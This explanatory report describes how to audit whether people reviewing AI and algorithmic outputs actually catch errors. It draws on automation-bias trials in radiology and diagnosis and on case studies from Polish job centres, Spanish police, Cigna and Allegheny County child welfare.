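Call the inputs X, the person's decision Ŷ and the eventual outcome Y. If the person adds nothing to the inputs, then among cases with the same X, the decision says nothing about the outcome. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, meaning that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. The test looks for evidence against it:

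1. Pair cases with identical or nearly identical inputs.
2. Count the errors in the real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
5. Calculate the share of shuffled versions with no more errors than the real one, counting ties as better or worse at random.

That share is approximately the p-value. If it is tiny, the real decisions fit the outcomes too well to be luck.

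For example, two emergency patients might have the same pulse, blood pressure and test results. The doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and discharges the second, who recovers at home. Swapping those decisions would create two errors. A doctor relying only on the recorded facts would have no reason to admit one patient rather than the other, and would choose correctly in about half of such pairs.

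Alur and colleagues applied the test to patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals. They counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Discharge was an error if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only two would have removed them. If swaps were equally likely to add or remove errors, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur less than once in ten billion trials.

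The other 956 pairs were uninformative because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. The doctors admitted most patients, so in most pairs they admitted both, and the test therefore needs many pairs. With 100 pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 250 pairs, the split was 12 to one and the p-value fell to 0.003. Using all 1,808 possible pairs gave a split of 66 to four, but 265 of those pairs were not exact matches, which weakens the justification for the swap.

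The doctors may have asked patients about blood thinners, for instance, which make severe bleeding more likely but do not count towards the risk score. The test cannot identify what information the doctors used.

It also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. Admission could lead to a procedure that the patient would not otherwise have had, which would make the doctor seem to have foreseen the need for it. The problem is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. Auditors of AI outputs have to watch for the same problem. If staff investigate only the claims that a reviewer overrides, overrides will seem to uncover most of the fraud.

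Some inputs, such as images, rarely match exactly. For these, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024) instead group cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, then check whether human judgments still predict outcomes within each group. On an X-ray task, people were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgments improved the predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients.

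### What a positive or null result means for review

A positive result shows that at least some reviewers use relevant information that the algorithm lacks, but not that all of them do. A team could get a positive result because of a few perceptive reviewers, even if everyone else approves without looking.

A null result does not prove rubber-stamping. The sample may have too few informative pairs, or the algorithm may already have all the useful information. Suppose the AI misadds an invoice and a careful reviewer corrects the total. The reviewer has exercised judgment using only the information on the invoice. Pairing cases by document would never reveal this kind of correction, because two identical invoices have the same correct total. Pairing outputs by the AI's answer and confidence score could reveal it, because two outputs can share a score even when one is right and the other is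 wrong.

The emergency doctors made their own decisions rather than approving AI outputs, and the researchers afterwards compared these decisions with the information in a risk score. The study is therefore evidence that doctors have something to add, but it does not show whether they would still add it with a recommendation already on the screen.

An auditor who has the answers reviewers gave before seeing the AI's can run the test twice on outputs paired by the AI's answer and score, once with those first answers and once with the final ones. If the first answers predict which outputs are right but the final ones don't, the reviewers had useful knowledge and set it aside when they saw the AI's answer.

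## Using the audit in clinical care

Most of the evidence on how doctors respond to wrong AI outputs comes from experiments in which researchers chose the errors. These experiments measure something close to a catch rate, and in several the rate is low even among experienced specialists.

### Trials of wrong advice

In the well-known 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested rating from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

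| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns matter to an auditor. Inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions. If nearly all their mistakes on mammograms with wrong suggestions came from adopting the suggested rating, they also rejected about 20% of the wrong ones. Their approval rate would then be about 80% at every confidence level. Their overrides would have caught no more errors than random rejection, even though a 20% override rate looks like healthy scepticism. The very experienced radiologists rejected about 18% of right suggestions and at least 45% of wrong ones, so their approval curve would rise with confidence.

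The supposed AI got 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which made it much worse than a product a hospital would be likely to keep. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience protected these readers better than it protected the mammography specialists, although each group here had only three people.

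Doctors have also accepted wrong outputs while treating patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. They accepted wrong outputs less often than participants in most of the experiments.

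Language models can mislead doctors trained to use them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using these models and evaluating their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

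That average covers all six cases, so it understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time when all the advice was error-free and 76.1% when three of the six recommendations were flawed. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, accuracy on the three flawed ones was about 62%, a drop of nearly 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger. When a tool is optional, the log needs to record whether the clinician opened the output. Otherwise, a doctor who reached the same answer without looking at the output would count as having approved it.

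In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, and half of the 48 participants gave a first read before seeing the AI's answer. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, those participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The gap on its own could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that a first read protects against a failing system.

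The accuracy of the first reads did not fall significantly between stages, so the recordings had not become harder and participants were giving up right answers. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI, possibly because they had learned beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked about changes. Few real systems would fail so completely, and the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last stage. But the mismatch gave participants another sign that something was wrong, and most still didn't report a problem.

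Qazi and colleagues (2026) have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

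The nudge may be worth using, but the result doesn't establish that physicians checked the advice more carefully. If the lights tended to be red for wrong recommendations, a physician who just distrusted red lights would also have scored higher. As with confidence scores, an auditor should compare right and wrong recommendations that had the same colour of light.

The log should also record how the AI presented its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which wrong advice was more likely to mislead radiologists when it came as a list of possible diagnoses.

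### Wrong information or deference to machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that such effects may come from wrong information in general, not from deference to machines. A colleague's mistaken note might mislead a doctor just as badly. The trials by Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out, because all the planted errors came from an AI system.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to AI and human advice. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made physicians much less accurate under either label. The label did not significantly affect accuracy, even though the radiologists in the study rated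 the supposed AI advice as poorer.

That supports the objection, with two reservations. The 138 radiologists gave only about 138 diagnoses on wrong advice under each label. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 12 points either way, so a moderate extra deference to machines could have gone unnoticed. A label on eight cases also can't reproduce months of working with a system that is nearly always right, when deference would be most likely to develop.

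An auditor would separate the explanations by randomly giving readers one of four versions of the same case: no advice, right advice, wrong advice labelled as the AI's, or the same wrong advice labelled as a colleague's. The gap between no advice and wrong advice measures the harm from wrong information, and the gap between the two labels measures how much of that harm comes from attributing the advice to the AI.

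By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a 29-point harm like the one estimated above would take about 34 readings per version. Detecting a ten-point difference between labels, such as 40% against 50% right, would take nearly 390 readings per label, so several hospitals would need to run the audit together.

A single department can usually leave open whether AI suggestions in particular mislead radiologists or whether any confident suggestion does, since a missed tumour harms the patient equally in both cases. The answer matters more when choosing a remedy, because warnings about AI will do little if a confident note from a person is just as misleading.

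### Diagnoses that come late or never

In medicine, a reference answer often takes years to obtain. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used two years of follow-up to establish which women in their sample were healthy. A hospital that waits that long may replace the AI system before finishing the audit.

An audit of cancer screening can miss errors if it closes too early. According to Sánchez's review of clinical reasoning, radiologists using AI in MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds, and an audit that closed before this follow-up would record no missed cancers. Some of these later cancers would not have been visible on the original mammogram, so experts have to look back at the images before counting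 them as errors.

The delay also depends on the decision. A suspicious reading may lead to a biopsy within weeks, while a clear one may lead to no further test until the next screening. Using only the results that have arrived would therefore introduce verification bias. Rereading a random sample of both suspicious and clear cases avoids this.

If the AI and the doctor both overlook a slow-growing tumour and the patient dies of something else, nobody may ever discover the error. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that even an obvious injury is not always reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An auditor therefore can't use the number of incident reports to estimate the error rate.

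Experts may also disagree about the right answer, as the panel did on many of the knee X-rays discussed earlier. Grouping answers by what would happen to the patient can keep small disagreements from counting as errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, treats BI-RADS 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant, so a trainee who chooses 2 when the reference answer is 1 is still marked correct. The study scores the recommended next step separately, because a doctor can misjudge the category and still order the right test.

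When there are more than two possible answers, a doctor can reject a wrong output and still give a wrong answer. For example, a radiologist might change the AI's score from 2 to 3 when the correct score is 5. The auditor should report both the catch rate and the share of wrong outputs that the doctor changed to the correct answer.

### Too few cases to judge one doctor

A doctor may see very few low-confidence outputs. An endocrinologist who reviews 200 AI-read thyroid scans in six months might see only ten of them, and a careful reviewer can approve ten in a row by chance, as the earlier examples showed.

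Apparent differences between doctors can be mostly luck, even in a large experiment. Gaube and colleagues classed 28% of the radiologists as susceptible because they gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Another 28% were right both times. The radiologists were right in about half of these cases. If each had a 50% chance of being right each time, 25% would be right both times and 25% wrong both times, so the results are little evidence of lasting differences. A hospital that selected people for retraining based on two cases each would be choosing almost at random.

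### Overrides that respect the patient's wishes

A doctor can be right to override an AI's output even when it is medically correct. For example, the AI might recommend a biopsy that a frail 88-year-old patient doesn't want. If doctors override 12 of 100 medically correct recommendations, eight of them for reasons like this, the false rejection rate calculated from the log is 12%, but only about 4% of the recommendations were rejected by mistake.

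A doctor can agree with the AI that a nodule is suspicious and still decide against a biopsy because the patient doesn't want one, so the log should record the doctor's judgment of the finding separately from the decision about what to do next. If patients' wishes are unrelated to the AI's accuracy, these overrides lower the whole approval curve without flattening it much. A doctor could also use "patient preference" as an easy excuse, so the auditor should check a sample of these overrides against the consultation notes.

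Doctors can also approve an output that they believe is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy, and risking liability if the AI proves right. A doctor who approves for this reason has judged the case but not acted on that judgment. The approval curve can't distinguish this from rubber-stamping, but a first read can. The remedy would be to change the rules on documentation and liability rather than to train the doctor, who already believes the AI is wrong.

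### The harm from rejecting correct advice

An audit that looks only for wrong approvals could push doctors to ignore good advice. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those using conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it less effectively than the researchers did, but they probably also ignored some correct answers.

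The first stage of the heart-sound experiment supports the same conclusion. The AI was right 90% of the time, and participants were right 81% of the time with its help, so they would have done better by approving every output. But they could not have known when that policy would stop being safe, and by the last stage it would have made every answer wrong.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's information. A clinical audit should report the false rejection rate alongside the catch rate, and describe the likely consequences of rejecting a correct output and of approving a wrong one.

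### Where researchers can safely plant errors

A hospital shouldn't attach a deliberately wrong AI output to a real patient's live record. The doctor might act on it, a colleague might read it before anyone corrects it, and the patient gains nothing from the risk. Blocking the final report isn't enough protection, because clinicians often act on a preliminary finding or a phone call. Three other settings are safer:

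| Setting | How it works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Doctors diagnose written or invented cases outside working hours | Real consequences, the patient and the full medical record |
| Archived cases | Doctors review past patients' images, including ones the AI got wrong | The usual interruptions and the usual rarity of disease |
| Shadow queue | Archived cases appear in a separate list on the ordinary workstation, and reports go nowhere | Consequences, because doctors know that no patient is waiting |

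Evans and colleagues tested radiologists in conditions closer to live care by adding old mammograms under fictitious names to their daily work. A hospital could do the same with archived cases that the AI got wrong, shown with the AI's outputs, if the radiologists consent and the software keeps the test reports out of real records. Each test case takes time from real patients, so a busy emergency department may reasonably refuse.

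Errors and disease are usually much more common in tests than in live care, so catch rates from tests can be misleading. Half of the mammograms in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed cancer, whereas radiologists with AI support in MASAI found cancer in about one in 160 women. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes mistakes. Evans and colleagues likewise found that radiologists missed more of the planted cancers in daily work than in a separate test session.

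A test can also understate the share of errors that doctors catch in ordinary work. Doctors may take less care in an online test than with a patient, and they can't ask the patient a question or call a colleague. Schlicker and colleagues point out that their participants had no vital signs or other clinical information, but also that fatigue and time pressure would probably make oversight harder in practice. An auditor can estimate the gap by comparing the catch rate on archived cases with the catch rate experts find when they reread ordinary work, using errors of the same kind and confidence level.

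First reads and blinded second reads are easier to use in live care because neither adds wrong information. The treating doctor still sees the AI's genuine output before making the final decision.

### The dispute over clinician review

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. They think clinician review can protect patients if hospitals give clinicians four things: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. Hospitals would build these into how they buy, use, monitor and retire a system.

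In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) doubts that individual clinicians can carry this burden. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price adds that they are often unavailable. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's job loses its value in a town with no ophthalmologist if one has to check every answer. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to check random samples once the systems are in use.

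Medicine has a precedent for such a test. Sánchez's review describes a trial of a system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. The system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A regulator can judge the system from those figures without guessing how many of its mistakes a specialist would have caught.

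Supporters of clinician review can point to MASAI, in which radiologists working with AI found about 29% more cancers than those using standard double reading and had a 44% lower reading workload. But MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, adding people to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

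Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging success by whether doctors with AI outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than doctors without AI. Their participants did not outperform the AI when it was 90% accurate, and they did worse than doctors without AI when its accuracy was 60% or less.

The first test becomes harder to pass as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time. The careful reviewer from earlier sections, who catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs, would catch 3.5 errors per 100 outputs but reject 4.75 correct ones. If every override reverses a yes-or-no answer, the review adds slightly more mistakes than it removes. To break even at the same catch rate, the reviewer could reject no more than about 3.7% of correct outputs. The review may still be worthwhile when a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

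The trials support part of each position. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked and had full power to disagree with the AI. But they lacked accurate knowledge of how well it was working, and the other conditions did not make up for that. The physicians trained by Qazi and colleagues knew that language models make mistakes, and wrong advice still misled them. Meeting the four conditions is sensible, but a hospital can't assume that doing so produces a high catch rate.

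Even when a system is tested as if oversight were minimal, a good result at one hospital may not carry over to another. Price cites a pneumonia-detection algorithm that had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings and failed elsewhere. Hospitals therefore need local checks either way, but smaller ones may lack the staff for them.

The two proposals are compatible in practice. Price accepts that clinicians will stay involved for a long time and wants hospitals to give them clear roles, train them and monitor the results. The proposals differ on how much protection a regulator should assume clinicians provide before anyone has measured it. Price's assumption is the safer starting point, so a hospital should count on clinicians to catch only the share of errors it has measured them catching.

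### A plan for one radiology department

Radiology is a practical place to start because it accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine.

Suppose a department has 12 radiologists and an AI system that marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The system reads 24,000 X-rays in six months, and a pilot has measured its accuracy at each confidence level. The last column shows the approval rate expected from careful reviewers.

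| Confidence | Outputs | AI accuracy | Expected errors | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 70% | 360 | 76% |
| Middle | 3,600 | 88% | 432 | 87% |
| High | 19,200 | 97% | 576 | 93% |

Before the audit begins, the department defines an approval as accepting the AI's finding, whatever the doctor then decides to do for the patient. It also sets a margin of four percentage points for calling the curve flat. If a team caught only 20% of errors and rejected 5% of correct outputs, its approval rate would rise by about four points between low and high confidence, compared with nearly 18 for careful reviewers.

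The audit has four parts:

| Part | Amount | Radiologists' time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval curve | All 24,000 outputs | None |
| Expert rereading | 200 low-confidence and 200 high-confidence X-rays | About 45 hours |
| Archived cases in a shadow queue | 60 per radiologist, including 20 that the AI got wrong | 36 hours |
| First reads in live care | 120 low-confidence and 192 high-confidence X-rays | About 5 hours |

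The estimates allow three minutes per reading and one extra minute per first read. The total of 86 hours is about 7% of the 1,200 hours the department would spend reading the 24,000 X-rays at three minutes each.

For the expert rereading, two radiologists from another hospital read each X-ray without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. A third settles disagreements, and any of the three can answer "indeterminate". The estimate is based on disagreements in a quarter of cases. The rereading should take place within a week of the original report, because some of the mistakes found will require a phone call to the patient.

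Suppose the team approved 1,152 of the 1,200 low-confidence outputs, or 96%. The experts reread all 48 overridden X-rays and a random 152 of the approved ones, and find that the AI was wrong on 30 of the overridden X-rays and 43 of the approved ones. Scaling the 43 errors up to all 1,152 approvals gives about 326 wrong approvals. The team therefore caught 30 of about 356 errors, or 8%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 11%.

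The high-confidence sample will contain only about six errors, too few for a useful catch rate. The archived cases should therefore include AI errors at every confidence level, confirmed by later scans or biopsies. The department can draw 60 wrong outputs and 120 right ones from its archive and give each radiologist a different set of 20 wrong and 40 right. Each radiologist can then review ten a week for six weeks instead of all 60 in one long session.

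A careful radiologist would catch about 14 of the 20 errors, and would catch seven or fewer only about once in 800 tests. The department should follow up individually only with radiologists who score that low. In a team of 12 careful radiologists, this rule would have less than a 2% chance of wrongly flagging anyone. The follow-up should start with a conversation and a second set of cases.

For the first reads, software randomly selects 10% of low-confidence outputs and 1% of high-confidence ones, and prompts the radiologist for a finding before showing the AI's. About 36 of the 120 low-confidence outputs will be wrong, which is too few to compare individuals but enough to show whether the team often abandons correct findings after seeing the AI's.

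If the radiologists catch 8% of low-confidence errors in daily work but 65% of similar errors in the archive, they are missing many errors that they are able to recognise. The department should look first at workload, interruptions and the way the screen presents the AI's answer. It could also send all low-confidence X-rays to a second radiologist, which would take about ten hours a month for 200 X-rays.

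If the team catches few errors in either setting, more time on the same image is unlikely to help. The department could send these X-rays to a chest specialist or order a CT scan when the stakes justify it. It should stop describing the review as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes until a new test gives a better result. If the radiologists catch most errors but also reject many correct outputs, the department should study those rejections before asking anyone to be stricter.

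Twelve months after the last X-ray, the auditor looks up later scans and biopsy results for the 400 patients in the expert sample, corrects any reference answers that have proved wrong, and recalculates the catch rate. If the supplier updates the AI before then, the department starts a new approval curve and repeats the shadow-queue test with the new version's errors. The test takes each radiologist about three hours.

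## Using the audit in public services, insurance and policing

Outside medicine, the public evidence on human review often consists of a single figure, such as an agreement rate or an average review time. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, points out that independent evaluations of systems in use are scarce. Three of the best-known figures come from Polish job centres, Spanish police and a US health insurer. An auditor cannot tell from any of them how well people were reviewing without also knowing how often the system was wrong.

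### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third fell into the third profile, which in practice offered most of them no help, and they had no right of appeal. The system scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile.

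Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a ministry letter showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, an approval rate of 99.42%. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts overrides at just under one in 100. It concludes that the computer made the final decision in many areas, though in others its result was only part of a wider assessment.

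If the system put 10% of people in the wrong profile, counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of those mistakes by changing the profile. If it was wrong about only 1% of people, they could have corrected more than half.

Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled that many people and overrides had been spread randomly, about three-quarters of counsellors would have made at least one. This rough calculation suggests that some counsellors or offices overrode much more than others. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides, according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), so an auditor would want a separate rate for each office.

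The override rate also misses the decisions counsellors made while filling in the form. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take up work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Others looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health, or made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it.

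Counsellors therefore had more influence than the 0.58% suggests, but they didn't necessarily use it well. The unemployed person couldn't see or correct the answers the counsellor had ticked.

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the system as a simple rule-based algorithm, so an audit would need a substitute for confidence scores. One option is a person's distance from the cut-off between two profiles, because a single different answer could move someone near a cut-off into another profile. If counsellors changed about 0.6% of profiles near the cut-offs and about the same share of those far from them, they probably weren't giving doubtful cases extra attention.

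To measure correctness, a second counsellor could interview a random sample of people again, with plenty of time and without seeing the first answers. This would also reveal wrong answers on the form, which can't be detected from distance to a cut-off.

Poland abolished the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data the system could use. The ruling was about procedure, not the quality of the counsellors' review.

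### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether officers are judging for themselves.

The 95% figure doesn't distinguish between overrides that raise a risk level, which may give a woman more protection, and those that lower it, which may take protection away. Suppose the algorithm understates the risk in 800 of 10,000 cases, and officers change 500 results. If all 500 changes raised the risk level, officers corrected at most 63% of those errors. If 300 of the changes lowered it, they corrected at most 200 errors, or 25%. An auditor should therefore report the two kinds of override separately, and compare results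 near the boundary between two risk levels with results far from it.

Correctness is harder to establish because police protection can change what happens next. If an officer raises the risk level and the extra protection prevents an attack, the record will look the same as if the woman had never been in danger. An attack on someone rated low-risk also doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since some people at low risk will still be attacked. The auditor could instead ask experienced assessors to re-rate a random sample of files without seeing the algorithm's result, the officer's decision or the outcome.

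### Cigna's claim denials

In 2023, the newsroom ProPublica reported on a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to check whether a treatment matched an approved list of diagnoses. When there was no match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took this to show that doctors were rejecting claims without reading them. Cigna disputed the report, saying the system was a simple way to speed up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

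A short review time is usually weak evidence of rubber-stamping, but 300,000 reviews at 1.2 seconds each take 100 hours in total. If reading a patient's file takes two minutes, the doctors could have read at most 3,000 files in that time, or 1% of the total. This is good evidence that the doctors issued nearly all of the denials without making a judgment based on the patient's file.

It doesn't show how many denials were wrong. A mismatch between treatment and diagnosis may be a good reason to refuse payment, and a careful doctor might have refused most of the same claims. Successful appeals don't show this either, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

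An auditor could have independent doctors decide a random 200 of the denied claims from the full files. If they would have paid 30 of them, the estimated share of wrong denials would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. Across 300,000 claims, that would be between 32,000 and 62,000 wrong denials. A matching rule gives no confidence score, so the auditor could then compare types of treatment instead. If the reviewing doctors approved nearly every denial even for treatments where the list was often wrong, their review was not protecting patients from the list's mistakes.

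### A natural test in child welfare

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided much better evidence about human review than any of these figures. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the people involved. One model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the system labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

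The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the scores' inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the ones the system should have shown. Their sample was 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding reports without a score, those the law required the county to investigate and those linked to open investigations.

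Workers responded to the tool, although the share of reports they screened in stayed at about 45%. Their choices followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced. Among reports that belonged in the mandatory group, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%. The next table shows what happened when the display was wrong.

| Reports | Screened in |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
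| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

In the last two rows, workers screened in about twice the share of reports when the displayed score was too low. The shares would have been equal if workers had relied only on that score. Among reports that should have been mandatory, the share screened in hardly changed with the displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

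Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers recognised overstated risk. But some of the mistakes would have been too small for a worker to notice, such as a removal score of 18 instead of 17.

The results of the investigations support the workers' choices. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15 and too low, social workers offered services to more than half of the families they investigated, compared with 15% for the other investigated reports in that range. The workers had evidently picked out many families who needed help but looked less urgent because of the displayed score.

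### Why this is better evidence than an approval rate

On its own, the 66% screen-in rate for mandatory cases could mean that workers were exercising independent judgment or that they were ignoring a useful tool. Comparing reports with similar displayed scores, some correct and some wrong because of the fault, separates workers who used other information from workers who just followed the number. The workers were doing their real jobs and did not know the errors would later be used as a test. Planting false risk scores in child-abuse cases to run the same test would have been unethical.

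The study differs from a randomised test. The fault replaced real information with zeros, so it affected families with particular histories, and workers could see those histories in the county's records. A "correct" score was only the risk estimate the model was meant to produce, and it could still be wrong about a family. Data on services existed only for reports that workers had screened in, so they can't show how many families workers wrongly screened out.

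Workers who never looked at the score would also have screened in more reports with understated scores. That would be independent judgment, but it would not necessarily mean they had noticed the tool's mistakes. The overall change after August 2016 suggests that workers used the scores. But if a badly understated score made no difference to whether workers screened in a report that should have been mandatory, it is unclear why the tool's arrival raised the screen-in rate for those reports from 58% to 71%. There may have been too few badly understated scores to reveal a difference, or the tool may have changed how workers read the records in general.

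De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the workers could consult the original records as well as the score, and that they had learned to do the job without the score. People who join after such a tool arrives may not develop the same skill. The researchers also found no sign that workers were more willing to override mandatory cases for white children or for children from wealthier areas.

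Other organisations can run a version of this test on their own logs by recalculating past outputs with corrected data, finding the ones that would have been different, and comparing approval rates for right and wrong outputs with similar displayed scores. Detecting a difference as large as 60% against 30% requires about 42 cases in each group, according to the earlier sample-size formula. The system has to store the information it used at the time, because otherwise nobody can tell a software fault from a later change in the facts.

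### What makes people approve

In Poland, approving a profile took no extra effort, but changing one required a written justification. A message on the screen reminded counsellors that the system registered every change, and the ministry could inspect these changes. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most interviews the following year were shorter than that. If writing a justification took three minutes, an override would have lengthened the average interview by nearly 60%. AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions if someone later questioned an override.

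Extra steps don't always stop people from overriding the system. Allegheny's workers dropped 34% of the mandatory cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval. That rate isn't directly comparable with Poland's 0.58%, because Allegheny's applies only to the highest-risk cases and the workers were supposed to consider more than risk. But the contrast suggests that an organisation can require a second opinion on overrides without suppressing them, if staff have the time, information and backing to disagree.

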